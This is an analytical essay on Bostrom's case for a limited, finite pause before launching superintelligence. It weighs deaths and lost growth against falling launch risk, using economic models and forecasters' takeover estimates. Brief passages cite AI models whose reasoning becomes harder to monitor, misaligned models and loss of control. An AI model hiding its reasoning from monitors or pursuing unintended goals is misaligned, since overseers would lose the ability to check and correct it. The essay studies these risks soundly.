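# Diminishing Returns to Delaying Advanced AI and the Case for a Limited Pause

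## What the argument for a limited pause says

A limited pause is a deliberate, finite delay in building or releasing very advanced AI. It gives researchers time to make the technology less dangerous, but it also delays the benefits, which could include cures for diseases that are killing people now. If each extra year adds less safety than the year before, while the harm from waiting another year stays about the same, then the best delay is longer than zero but still finite, which economists call an interior optimum.

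The argument concerns two kinds of AI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at human level, such as a single system that could keep a firm's accounts, draft its contracts and write its software as well as its staff do. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task, such as a system that could work out how to regrow the neurons that Alzheimer's disease destroys. The philosopher Nick Bostrom sets out the argument most fully in his working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He draws no sharp line between AGI and superintelligence because his reasoning does not depend on where the line falls.

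Launch is the moment such a system goes into full use, for example when a developer takes it out of a closed test environment and connects it to hospitals, factories and government offices. Bostrom treats launch as a single event to make the trade-off easier to see, though he grants in a footnote that real deployment may well be a long series of smaller steps. Launch risk is the probability that launching at a given time causes a catastrophe that kills everyone.

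### The premises

The argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Each year of delay costs people now alive about as much as the year before.
2. Delay lowers launch risk, because researchers use the time to make the system safer and to find out how dangerous it is.
3. Each further year lowers launch risk by less than the previous one, because researchers tend to solve the easier problems first.
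4. Therefore, beyond some point, another year of delay costs more than it saves.

The conclusion follows fairly safely from the premises. Launch risk cannot fall below zero, so yearly reductions that keep shrinking must eventually drop below any fixed yearly loss from waiting. This shows only that a delay should end at some point. The sizes of these reductions and losses determine whether it should last three months or sixty years, and whether it should begin at all. A pause is worth starting only if its first months do more good than harm. Someone who puts launch risk at 1% today can accept every premise and still want to launch at once, because a delay could remove so little risk.

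The premises also leave open whose lives count. The person-affecting view considers only how people fare if they exist now or will exist anyway, so a cancer patient who dies a year before the cure arrives has lost something, but a child who is never conceived has not. On the impersonal view, the lives of all possible future people count, so extinction this century would also mean the loss of everyone who might have lived in later centuries. The first premise refers to people now alive, which fits the person-affecting view. Someone who holds the impersonal view can agree that each year of delay does harm and still consider that harm tiny compared with losing the future that a failed launch would destroy.

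### Postponing an operation

Bostrom compares the choice to one faced by a patient with advanced coronary artery disease. Without bypass surgery, the patient can expect to live several more months, with a small daily risk of death that adds up. Surgery carries a much higher immediate risk of death but, if it works, gives the patient many more years in better health. The patient may have reason to delay the operation, since a more skilful surgeon might become available.

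An example with invented numbers shows how such a patient should think. Suppose the disease is slower than the one Bostrom describes and kills 3% of waiting patients each year. The surgeon loses 20% of patients today but is improving, and will lose 12% a year from now, then 8%, 6% and 5% in the three years after that.

| Years of waiting | Chance of surviving the wait | Chance of dying in surgery | Chance of surviving both |
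|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 20% | 80.0% |
| 1 | 97.0% | 12% | 85.4% |
| 2 | 94.1% | 8% | 86.6% |
| 3 | 91.3% | 6% | 85.8% |
| 4 | 88.5% | 5% | 84.1% |

The first year of waiting lowers the risk of surgery by eight percentage points and adds about three points of risk from the disease. The second year lowers the surgical risk by four points, which still outweighs the added risk from the disease. The third year would lower it by only two, so the patient should have the operation after two years, at a risk of 8%, even though that risk would fall to 6% a year later. This marginal reasoning compares the benefit of waiting one more year with the harm from that same year. Asking whether the operation is "safe yet" gives worse answers. A patient who waited for the surgical risk to fall to 5% would have a lower chance of surviving than one who had the operation after a single year.

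Bostrom uses the surgery analogy instead of a comparison to Russian roulette, which he rejects. Tam Hunt and Roman Yampolskiy called building superintelligence riskier than Russian roulette in a 2023 article for the magazine *Nautilus*, and Bostrom lists the computer scientist Stuart Russell among others who use the image. A roulette player can avoid harm by putting the revolver down, but a heart patient who refuses surgery still has heart disease. Bostrom argues that people now alive are in the patient's position, because about 170,000 of them already die every day.

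There are two good reasons not to press the surgery comparison too far. First, every individual has a fatal condition, but the human species has so far outlived its members and looks much less like a patient with months to live, so the comparison relies on the person-affecting view. Second, patients decide for themselves, whereas whoever launches superintelligence would decide for everybody. Jan Kulveit, commenting on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, objected that the analysis hands the decision to a utilitarian planner and gives the patient's own preferences no place. Bostrom replied that working out the trade-offs can inform a choice without settling who ought to make it. That reply defends the calculations but leaves open who may consent to the operation on behalf of eight billion people.

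### What the rivals deny

People who would launch as soon as possible mostly deny that delay lowers launch risk by much. Matthew Barnett defends this position in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (2026). He argues that aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthesia became safer because people used them at scale, saw what went wrong and fixed it in the next version, and that a halt would interrupt this process. He also thinks AI is very unlikely to cause human extinction. He would still trade years against risk, accepting one year of delay if it cut the probability of extinction by ten percentage points but refusing ten years for a single point. He disagrees with advocates of a limited pause about how much risk a year of delay removes. The weakness of his historical cases is that engineers could learn from failures such as air crashes only because those failures could not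 kill everyone.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want a far longer delay. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they call for a global ban on advanced AI, its computing infrastructure and research into better algorithms. The treaty they propose has no end date, but Bostrom reads them as favouring superintelligence eventually, after a very long wait and with a team of genetically engineered geniuses to help steer the transition. Anyone who expects such help has reason to reject the premise that each year of safety work achieves less than the one before, because abler researchers might make the most progress in the later years.

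Someone can accept the whole argument and still favor decades of delay. If the risk of disaster at launch starts close to certainty and research lowers it slowly, each year of delay removes a little more risk for a long time. Bostrom's calculations give waits of several decades in such cases. Much of his disagreement with Yudkowsky and Soares, who regard disaster as almost certain, comes from their different estimates of the initial risk.

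A permanent ban needs a stronger claim than a limited pause does. One such claim is that delay will never bring the risk down. If a launch would almost surely kill everyone and no research could change that, the best date is never, and Bostrom accepts this as a corner case of his model. Another claim is that people would not lose very much by going without superintelligence. Several commenters on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* made points that support this. One proposed that enhanced human intelligence and ordinary longevity research could deliver much of the same benefit with less danger, and another observed that most people give no priority to living for centuries. Others refuse to weigh benefits against extinction at all, and hold that exposing the whole species to even a one-in-ten chance of it is wildly irresponsible.

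Some critics want the launch of superintelligence to depend on a condition rather than a date. In *Full speed ahead!*, an essay attacking Bostrom's paper, the mathematician Olle Häggström asks for informed consent from a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence. He concedes that requiring everybody's consent would amount to a blanket ban. One of the forum commenters likewise expected a global pause to have no preset length and to end when the world agreed that the technology was safe or that the risk was worth taking. A pause on those terms could be short or endless, regardless of what length had been calculated to be best.

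### Slowing, halting and holding back

"Delay" can mean slower development, a halt in training, or holding back a finished system. A year of any of these moves the launch back by a year, but they differ in what the public goes without in the meantime and in what safety researchers can study.

Slower development means that companies keep building more capable systems but take longer to do so. It can be a side effect of policies that governments adopt for other reasons. Bostrom mentions restrictions on chip exports, taxes on data centres and employment laws that make it harder to lay off workers.

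A halt in training stops developers from producing models above some level of ability. The best-known request for one is *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for at least six months. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that the letter did not ask for a halt to all AI research or to systems already on the market.

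A developer holds back a finished system when it has the capability for AGI but chooses not to put it into full use yet. Researchers can then test the system itself instead of inferring its behavior from weaker predecessors. Bostrom's advice, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", calls for a delay at this stage, before the developer scales the system up fully or releases it widely. However, a dangerous system already exists by then, and somebody could steal it or misuse it inside the company. *We're Not Ready*, an essay on pausing and on the safety policies of AI developers, cites restricting the deployment of large language models but not their training as an example of "totally mis-aimed" regulation. Whether holding back is the best kind of delay or a dangerous half-measure depends on how much of the risk begins only at launch.

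### Where the question came from

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) considered what is lost by developing advanced technology later than one could. He concluded that safety outweighs speed by an enormous margin for anyone who counts all possible future lives. In a short final section, he wrote that people who count mainly those already living could not simply put safety first, because they would have to balance the risk of dying of old age against the risk of dying in a catastrophe that destroys the species. His 2026 paper works out that balance in detail.

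The public argument over the 2023 letter came in between. The letter called for a pause that outsiders could verify, but didn't explain how they would do so. Fortune (2023) reported that it also called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree to one. Six months later, the letter had more than 30,000 signatures, but the laboratories had not paused. Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, told The Guardian (2023) that executives were locked in a "race to the bottom" and so had not stopped.

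Writers on AI risk debated a pause later that year. *Pause For Thought*, a summary of the debate, says they disagreed about whether a pause could work, whether it would do good, and when it should start and end. The organisers found nobody willing to defend a plain six-month pause, although many of the participants had signed the letter. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* judged an indefinite pause substantially worse than a brief one.

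Bostrom says earlier formal work on timing mostly took the impersonal view. His 2026 paper takes the person-affecting view and leaves the impersonal analysis for later, though that analysis "might never get done", according to a preface to the forum version. The paper also leaves out what he calls arcane considerations, including the possibility that we live in a simulation, the existence of aliens and the moral status of digital minds. He says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

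He is also guarded about the moral premise. In the comments under the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he wrote that he would not argue that the person-affecting stance is correct, and suggested it might be one component of a more complex view. In the PDF he writes that it becomes "clear" that individual life expectancy is higher if superintelligence arrives reasonably soon, but the forum version uses "plausible" instead. The weaker word suits a result that depends on assumed values for the risk and for how long people would live after a successful launch.

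Häggström finds these limits too convenient. He complains that Bostrom can disown any reckless conclusion as the mere output of a calculation, while politicians and AI executives take the paper as a reason to hurry. This complaint is about how people will use the paper, and the calculation could be sound even if he is right. The calculation can establish only which launch date would be best for people alive today if nothing mattered except the length and quality of their own lives.

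## What each year of delay costs people alive today

Roughly 170,000 people die each day, or about 62 million a year. On the person-affecting view, the main harm of delay is those deaths that an earlier launch would have prevented.

Bostrom assumes that after a successful launch everyone would face the risk of death that healthy people in their early twenties face today, mostly from accidents and other external causes. At that rate about 6 million of the world's 8.3 billion people would still die each year, leaving about 56 million deaths a year that a successful launch could prevent. But the launch could also kill everyone, in which case postponing it by a year would deprive nobody of a cure and give everyone another year of life. If the risk of that is 20%, the expected number of lives lost to a year's delay is 80% of 56 million, or about 45 million.

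### Launching now or never

Bostrom's first model compares only two options, launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. If it is never launched, he assumes the average person has 40 more years to live, which is the rounded difference between world life expectancy at birth (about 73) and the median age (a little over 30). If a launch succeeds, he assumes that rejuvenation medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07%. At a constant yearly risk, average remaining life is one divided by that risk, or about 1,400 years.

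If the launch risk is x, launching gives an average of (1 − x) × 1,400 years of life and refusing gives 40. Launching therefore lengthens the average life if x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

The general formula also allows for the quality of life. Launching is better when x is below 1 − (q0 × m1)/(q1 × m0), where m0 and m1 are yearly mortality before and after a successful launch, and q0 and q1 are the quality of a year of life before and after it. Bostrom gives these break-even risks:

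| Average remaining life after a successful launch | Life as good as now | Life twice as good | Life ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

In the second row, AI adds only 20 years to the 40 that people can already expect, perhaps because nobody finds a way to treat aging itself. The break-even risk then falls to one in three, unless life also becomes much better.

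No one should accept any of these risks if waiting is possible. In the first row, launching at 90% risk is better than never launching, but it would be foolish if a year's work could reduce the risk to 50%. Bostrom told a commenter on the forum version that reading the model as showing that a 97% risk is acceptable could be "highly misleading".

The average also doesn't show how big the gamble is. Launching with a 96% risk that everyone dies at once still gives an average of 56 years, but a person can reasonably prefer 40 fairly secure ones. Bostrom observes that few people would stake their lives on a coin flip to double their remaining years. In later models he counts each extra year for less than the one before, using a typical estimate from health economics. Applied directly to a choice between 40 and 1,400 years, that estimate lowers the break-even risk only from 97% to about 93%. For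 a choice between 40 and 60 years, the break-even risk falls from 33% to about 26%.

The break-even risk also depends on who gets the treatments. One commenter asked what would happen if only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires lived for 1,400 years. The average gain across everyone alive would be about four hours of life, and the break-even risk would drop to roughly 1 in 80,000. Less extreme inequality has a much smaller effect. If one person in ten got the treatments and the rest gained nothing, the break-even risk would still be 77%.

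When the gain from AI is modest, the risk worth accepting depends heavily on age. If AI added 20 years to everyone's life, a child with 70 years left would break even at a 22% risk of death, while an 80-year-old with eight years left would break even at 71%. Bostrom accepts that people's interests conflict. The old, the sick and the poor have less to lose from an early launch, and many of them would not live to see a safer one.

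### Deaths come late in life

An average of 40 remaining years corresponds to a yearly death rate of one in 40, or 2.5%, and Bostrom applies that rate to everyone in every year before launch. The actual rate is about 0.75%, based on 62 million deaths a year among 8.3 billion people. United Nations estimates are similar. INED's *All countries*, a table from the French institute for demographic studies, lists 7.7 deaths a year per 1,000 people, and StatisticsTimes gives 7.67 for 2025. At Bostrom's rate, about 205 million people would die in the first year of a delay, more than three times the actual number.

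The average of 40 years is reasonable, but a constant death rate puts the deaths in the wrong years. It gives a 30-year-old and a 90-year-old the same chance of dying in the next year. It also implies that 8% of people alive today will still be alive in a century, including some who are already 60.

Death rates depend heavily on a population's age, according to Our World in Data's *Death rate* (2024). Europeans live about 15 years longer than Africans on average, yet INED lists 11.4 deaths per 1,000 people in Europe and only 7.5 in Africa. Europe's rate is higher because 21% of Europeans are 65 or older, compared with 4% of Africans. The world's population is also aging, and StatisticsTimes expects its death rate to rise after 2026. The rate will rise faster among people alive today, because no newborns can join that group and hold down its average age.

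The assumption of a constant mortality rate matters. Suppose instead that yearly mortality among people now alive starts at 0.75% and grows by 3.8% a year. The average person still has 40 years left, but fewer of the deaths come in the early years.

| Years from now | Dead at a constant 2.5% a year | Dead if mortality starts at 0.75% and rises |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 0.8% |
| 10 | 22% | 9% |
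| 20 | 39% | 20% |
| 40 | 63% | 50% |
| 60 | 78% | 81% |
| 80 | 86% | 98% |

The harm from each year of delay therefore starts low and rises, so the premise that it stays about the same from year to year is not quite right. This strengthens the case for eventually ending a delay, because each further year does more harm and adds less safety. It also means that the first few years of a pause do about a third of the harm that Bostrom's rate implies, which favors a somewhat longer pause than he calculates in cases where the best pause is short.

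Some people would discount the loss from delay further, arguing that most of those who die have already had a full life. Bostrom considers the idea that a life is like a cup, which seventy or so years fill up. He replies that old age looks unattractive mainly because of illness, pain and loneliness, which rejuvenation would remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value their time even when they are ill, but it provides little evidence about whether they would want several more centuries.

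### What could change the cost while people wait

The death rate could also fall or rise during a delay for reasons other than age. Bostrom gives the example of a treatment that arrives within five years, without superintelligence, and cuts the rate of age-related decline by 90%. About as many people would then die during a 50-year delay as would die in nine and a half years at present death rates, because the present rate would apply for five years and a tenth of it for the other 45. People would have less reason to hurry even before the treatment arrived, if they could confidently expect it.

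Bostrom gives no estimate of how likely a breakthrough in longevity medicine is. One commenter called this a glaring omission, given how much detail the paper devotes to the speed of safety research. Bostrom replied that technical progress in longevity medicine has been slow so far, though AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. He also conceded that cryonics, the freezing of bodies or brains in the hope of later revival, could lower the death toll of a delay, since anyone who could later be revived would not count towards it. He thinks there is a fair chance that existing methods already preserve people well enough, but almost nobody uses them.

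Weaker AI can also save lives during a pause. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, pointed to its use in protein folding, drug discovery and evaluating images. A delay deprives people only of what superintelligence would add to the systems they keep using. A limit on training larger models leaves today's tools in laboratories and hospitals, so it harms patients less than a ban that also removes them.

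Bostrom doubts that systems just short of AGI would lower death rates quickly, because many new treatments must go through long clinical trials and then take more time to reach most of the world. This doubt is reasonable, but it also applies to superintelligence, yet his now-or-never model assumes that mortality falls to 0.07% on the day of launch. A superintelligent system might predict drugs' effects well enough to shorten trials, but factories would still have to make the drugs and clinics would have to give them to eight billion people.

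A year of delay would lead to at least as many deaths if trials are slow as if they are fast. Suppose treatments reach everyone ten years after launch. Under the rising death rate in the table above, 9% of people now alive would die before the treatments came, even with a launch today. Postponing the launch by a year would add the deaths that occur in the eleventh year from now. Those deaths amount to about 1% of today's population, slightly more than the share who will die next year, because the population will be older by then.

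Waiting could also become more dangerous. Bostrom suggests that systems close to AGI could raise the death rate before anyone launches AGI. They could, for example, help people make new bioweapons, control swarms of armed drones, disrupt politics or push rival states towards a major war. He thinks that if mortality changes suddenly around that time, it is more likely to rise than to fall. A pause that begins before such systems exist would postpone these dangers too, but one that begins after their release would prolong them. Dangers unrelated to AI, such as nuclear war, would continue in either case.

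Bostrom tests the effect of lower and higher mortality in a model where developers have just reached AGI capability and can choose how long to delay launching it. If the launch risk starts at 80% and safety progress follows one particular schedule, the best pause is 6.3 years. It grows to 18 years if mortality immediately falls to the level he expects from a successful launch, and shrinks to 2.6 years if mortality doubles to 5%. Both changes are extreme. The first gives people the full gain in lifespan without a launch, so better quality of life is the main remaining benefit of launching. The second would mean about 415 million deaths a year, nearly seven times the present number, because the 2.5% rate Bostrom starts from is already too high.

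### Extra wealth and extra years

Delay also postpones economic growth. In a 2024 study in *American Economic Review: Insights*, Stanford economist Jones asked how much extinction risk that growth would justify. In the simplest version of his model, society chooses how long to run an advanced AI. Each year of use raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Society weighs the extra consumption from another year against the chance of losing all the life that people would otherwise have.

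To compare the two, Jones estimates that a year of life is worth about $250,000 to an average American, or roughly six times the $40,000 that person consumes in a year. As people grow richer, an extra dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more. Society should stop running the AI once a year of life is worth ten times yearly consumption, because the 10% growth is ten times the 1% risk.

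How long society should run the AI depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number called γ (gamma). When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. Society should then run the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. When γ is 2, it should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57% and a 4% chance of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, society should never start the AI, for either value of γ.

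The results for γ = 2 are so cautious because wealth can add only a limited amount to wellbeing. On Jones's figures, infinite wealth would raise an average American's wellbeing by only about a sixth.

In a second model, society decides once whether to adopt the AI, and the whole risk comes at that moment. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. Jones calculates the highest risk of extinction worth taking in several cases:

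| γ | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings 10% growth and halves mortality | AI brings infinite consumption at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

For anyone with γ of 2 or 3, doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years justifies far more risk than unlimited wealth does. Jones counts a year gained from better medicine the same as a year lost to extinction, so extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does. If he is right, people alive today would lose mainly medical benefits from a delay, and they would lose fairly little if the postponed AI only made people richer.

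Jones's figures apply here only to a limited extent, because he made up the yearly risks of 1% and 2% for illustration and counts people born later as well as those alive now. He also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people, though he acknowledges that many people disagree. Another weakness is that, in his first model, the economy stops growing when society switches the AI off.

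Tom Houlden's *'The AI Dilemma'* (2024), which summarizes and extends Jones's work, corrects that last assumption by letting the economy grow at 2% a year without AI. Society then has less to gain from taking risks. In one case the best length of time to run the AI falls from 37 years to 15, and in another society should no longer run it at all. This is because, as with deaths, people lose from a delay only the difference between what they would have had with AI and what they get without it.

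Houlden also tests a six-month pause that lowers the yearly risk of extinction from 1% to either 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause is worthwhile only if extra consumption keeps much of its value as people get richer, and even then only if society cares strongly about the future or gets the larger reduction in risk. In the best case, the pause raises the value of the future by about 3%, while the losses in other cases are around 0.4%. The losses come from delaying the extra growth, since the exercise includes no medical benefits. Houlden also calculated the best length of pause, but in August 2025 he added a correction saying that an error in his code had made those original results wrong.

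### Whether rejuvenation would follow

Jones and Bostrom both get their highest tolerable risks by assuming that AI makes people live much longer, but neither shows that it would. Bostrom writes that life-extending treatments become "realistic and imminent" once superintelligence guides research, and he refers to earlier books and essays on the subject, but he doesn't work out how long the research would take. It may be slow even with superintelligence, because doctors may have to watch patients for decades to confirm that a treatment gives a 60-year-old another fifty healthy years.

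Bostrom says he picked the figure of 1,400 years "somewhat arbitrarily", to show that life expectancy can rise even when the launch risk is high. He also considers it conservative, because superintelligence might prevent accidents and infections as well as aging.

A better reply is that the now-or-never result holds even if rejuvenation is unlikely. Suppose a successful launch has only a 10% chance of giving people 1,400 years and otherwise gives them 60. They would then live 194 years on average, and the break-even risk would still be 79%. But it is that high mainly because of the small chance of a very long life. Someone who cared only about the next hundred years would break even at a 38% risk.

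Doubt about rejuvenation has a larger effect on the number of deaths that delay causes. If a successful launch has a 10% chance of bringing rejuvenation, a year's delay deprives an expected 5.6 million people of a very long life, rather than 56 million, even before allowing for the risk that the launch fails. Others would lose the smaller benefit of ordinary cures, which might have given them a few more years or decades.

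## How much risk each extra year removes

A delay makes a launch safer only if researchers use the time to lower the risk. In his first timing model, Bostrom assumes that they remove the same fraction of the remaining risk every year. If the risk starts at 50% and they remove a tenth of it each year, the first year lowers it by 5 percentage points, to 45%. The second year lowers it by a tenth of 45%, or 4.5 points, and the tenth year by about 1.9 points. The researchers work just as well in the tenth year as in the first, but less risk remains for them to remove.

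A starting risk p0 that shrinks by a fraction g each year becomes p0 × (1 − g)^t after t years. The continuous version is p0 × e^(−rt), with r = −ln(1 − g). If the risk shrinks by 10% a year, r is about 0.105 and the risk halves roughly every six and a half years.

The amount of risk an extra year removes depends as much on the starting risk as on the fraction removed. A year that removes a tenth of the risk lowers an 80% risk by eight percentage points, but a 2% risk by only 0.2 points.

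### When the fraction itself shrinks

People who speak of diminishing returns often mean the stronger claim that the fraction falls too, because researchers solve the easier problems first. The table compares the example above with one in which the fraction starts at 10% and shrinks by a fifth each year, to 8%, then 6.4% and so on. Both cases are only illustrations.

| Year | Risk left if the fraction stays at 10% | Points removed that year | Risk left if the fraction shrinks | Points removed that year |
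|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.0% | 5.0 | 45.0% | 5.0 |
| 2 | 40.5% | 4.5 | 41.4% | 3.6 |
| 5 | 29.5% | 3.3 | 35.3% | 1.5 |
| 10 | 17.4% | 1.9 | 31.5% | 0.4 |
| 20 | 6.1% | 0.7 | 30.1% | 0.04 |

After two years, the risk in the two cases differs by less than a percentage point, so someone deciding whether to wait one year can ignore the difference. Two years of good data would barely show which case applied. The difference matters for a delay of twenty years. If each year removes a constant fraction of the remaining risk, a long enough wait brings the risk arbitrarily close to zero, whereas in the other case it never falls below about 30%.

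The argument for a limited pause needs only the weaker claim, that each year removes fewer percentage points of risk than the year before, but even that could be false. Suppose launch risk came from ten separate problems, equally hard and equally dangerous, and researchers solved one a year. A risk of 50% would then fall by five percentage points every year until it reached zero. If each year of waiting also did about the same harm, people would have reason to launch immediately or to wait until all ten problems were solved, but not to stop partway.

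### Why research might slow down or speed up

Bostrom expects a burst of progress when researchers can first study a finished AGI system. He thinks that once they have dealt with the easier problems, only slow, fundamental research will remain. He assumes the rates in his models rather than estimating them from data.

Problems should run out faster in a halt than under slower development, because researchers in a halt study the same systems year after year. Under slower development they keep getting new systems, which bring new problems, and some of those will be easy. But the new problems also add danger, so solving more problems doesn't necessarily make a launch safer.

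Some research is also hard to speed up, since finding out how an AI model behaves over a year of use takes a year, however many people watch it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) includes this limit in a model of a leading AI company. In the model, moving all the company's computing power into safety research gives that research 20 times its usual amount but speeds up learning only 2.7 times. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, chose these returns for illustration. If they are roughly right, progress could slow once researchers have done everything that extra staff and computers can speed up. But a bigger budget could not then replace the missing time, which makes a delay more valuable compared with spending more on safety.

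Safety knowledge can also go out of date. Developers watch for misbehavior partly by reading the reasoning a model writes down before it answers. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, warns that this method may become less useful. He reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, a model from Anthropic, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. If researchers must keep replacing methods that have stopped working, part of each year's work only makes up for what was lost. A halt in training would prevent this loss while the halt lasted.

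There are also good reasons to expect research to speed up. Each new tool can help researchers build the next. For example, a reliable way of reading a model's internal activity would let them see why a training method failed and design a better one. Computing power is also growing. In the scenario of *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), a company that always gives 5% of its computing power to safety research doubles the amount it gives in six months.

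AI systems themselves may make the largest difference. Gan cites an argument by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that current models make safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago. Outsiders can't easily check how large such effects are. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the evaluation group METR, uses private data on how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to interpret much of it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research by July.

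Better AI assistance strengthens the case for delay only if it helps safety research in particular. If it helps capability research more, each month of full-speed AI development leaves safety researchers further behind. A halt in training would close that gap, but it would also stop the assistants from improving.

A delay also prolongs any danger from systems already in use. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) considers the extreme case in which safety researchers learn nothing, so slower development only prolongs that danger. A year's delay therefore reduces risk by the amount that researchers' learning in that year removes, minus any risk from living with existing systems for a year longer.

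### What forecasters estimate

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has estimated the risk under very different amounts of lead time, the time a developer or country can spend on safety before a competitor catches up. His *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) describes five levels of political support for safety. Under Plan A, strong international cooperation allows about ten years of safety work. Under Plan B, the US government secures one to three years. Under Plan C, the leading company uses its own lead of two to nine months. Plan D relies on a small team with limited computing power inside a company that gives it little support, and under Plan E hardly anyone makes a dedicated effort.

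Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. The difference is 68 points, or 6.8 a year if each of the ten years removes the same amount. If each year instead removes the same fraction of the remaining risk, about 21%, the first year removes about 16 points and the tenth fewer than two. Both patterns fit his two figures equally well, so the figures provide no evidence that returns diminish.

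These estimates also overstate how much delay alone would reduce risk. Plan A combines ten years with international cooperation, heavy investment and a slow, controlled increase in capability. Ten years in which companies did little safety work would remove much less risk. Some of the 68-point reduction may require hardly any delay, because a company could move from Plan E to Plan D by assigning a few people to safety work and giving them some computers.

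The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, gives estimates for a much shorter delay. The estimates cover the period between AI fully automating software engineering and AI outperforming top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, the group expects this period to last 18 months and puts the chance that people irreversibly lose control of AI at 75%. It puts the chance at about 40% if outside assessors estimate the risk each company poses and the government caps that risk.

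Gan uses these two estimates to work out how productive safety research would have to be. He treats the regulated case as a 12-month pause at the start of the period. Adding up the danger in every month gives a total, H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A probability of 75% corresponds to an H of 1.39, and 40% to 0.51. The pause itself adds about 0.02, so the year of research must cut the later danger from 1.39 to 0.49. Each month of research must remove 8.3% of all later danger, which comes to 64% over the year.

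At that rate, the first year of a pause lowers the probability by 35 points. Extending Gan's formula gives a further drop of 22 points in the second year, to 18%, and about 10 in the third, to 8%. The returns diminish quickly even though research does not slow down.

The result depends heavily on the estimates used. If the group had said 60% for the regulated case instead of 40%, the same method would give 3.6% a month instead of 8.3%. The starting risk matters too. Gan mentions surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates are between 5% and 10%. With a starting risk of 10% and the same 8.3% a month, a year's pause would lower the risk by about six points.

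Gan also tests what happens if knowledge goes out of date. In this version, the company moves the computing power it had used for capability research into safety during the 12-month pause, so safety research goes about twice as fast. The pause then removes 60 points if everything researchers learn still applies to the strongest models, and 44 if only half of it does.

Together, the estimates by Greenblatt and the AI Futures Project suggest that the fraction of remaining risk removed by each extra year also falls. Both start at a 75% risk. If one year brings the risk down to 40% and ten years bring it down to 7%, the first year removes 47% of the risk and each of the other nine removes about 18% of what remains. This is weak evidence, because the forecasters had different policies in mind and may have meant different things by losing control. The pattern would also disappear if the AI Futures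 Project were less confident in outside assessors.

Older estimates relate the risk to when AGI arrives. In a 2022 online forecasting thread, its creator put the risk of existential catastrophe at 60% if AGI came between 2025 and 2030, 55% if it came in the 2030s and 50% between 2040 and 2060. On these rough numbers, the risk falls on average by less than half a percentage point for each year AGI is delayed.

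A late arrival of AGI is different from a deliberate delay, because much else changes in the meantime. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* gives several examples. Governments and companies would have had longer to get used to AI, progress after the automation of AI research would probably be slower, and by 2045 China would be about as likely as the United States to be in the lead. A one-year pause would change little of this. But it could give researchers a year to study advanced systems, which they would not get if AGI came late because nobody knew how to build it.

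It would be more useful to ask many experts for their estimates at several lead times. The AI Futures Project has since published *AI 2040*, a plan that would spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). One of the plan's authors said in an online discussion that the group was trying to survey people it respected about how the chance of solving alignment depends on years of lead time. The author expected large gains from having years or decades of lead time instead of none. No results seem to have appeared. Results would show whether these experts expect later years to help less than earlier ones, though people chosen because the organizers respect them probably share many of the organizers' views.

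### What researchers have measured

Companies assess how dangerous their current models are, and a series of these assessments might seem to show how fast safety is improving. Anthropic has published two risk reports in 2026. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the personal website ai.rud.is, the second report rated the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings as "low", up from "very low". Misaligned models pursue goals their developers did not intend.

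The models also became more capable between the two reports, so the higher rating doesn't mean that safety research failed. To find out how much risk a year of research removes, someone would have to compare the danger of launching the same system with and without that year's research. Ratings of successive models mix the effects of better safety methods and greater capability.

In their October review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training, and thought the company's evidence far too weak to rule out misalignment with confidence. They relied only on Anthropic's own report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though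 it asked for no redactions. If the reviewers are right, a low rating can mislead, because much of today's safety comes from limited capability and would disappear with superintelligence.

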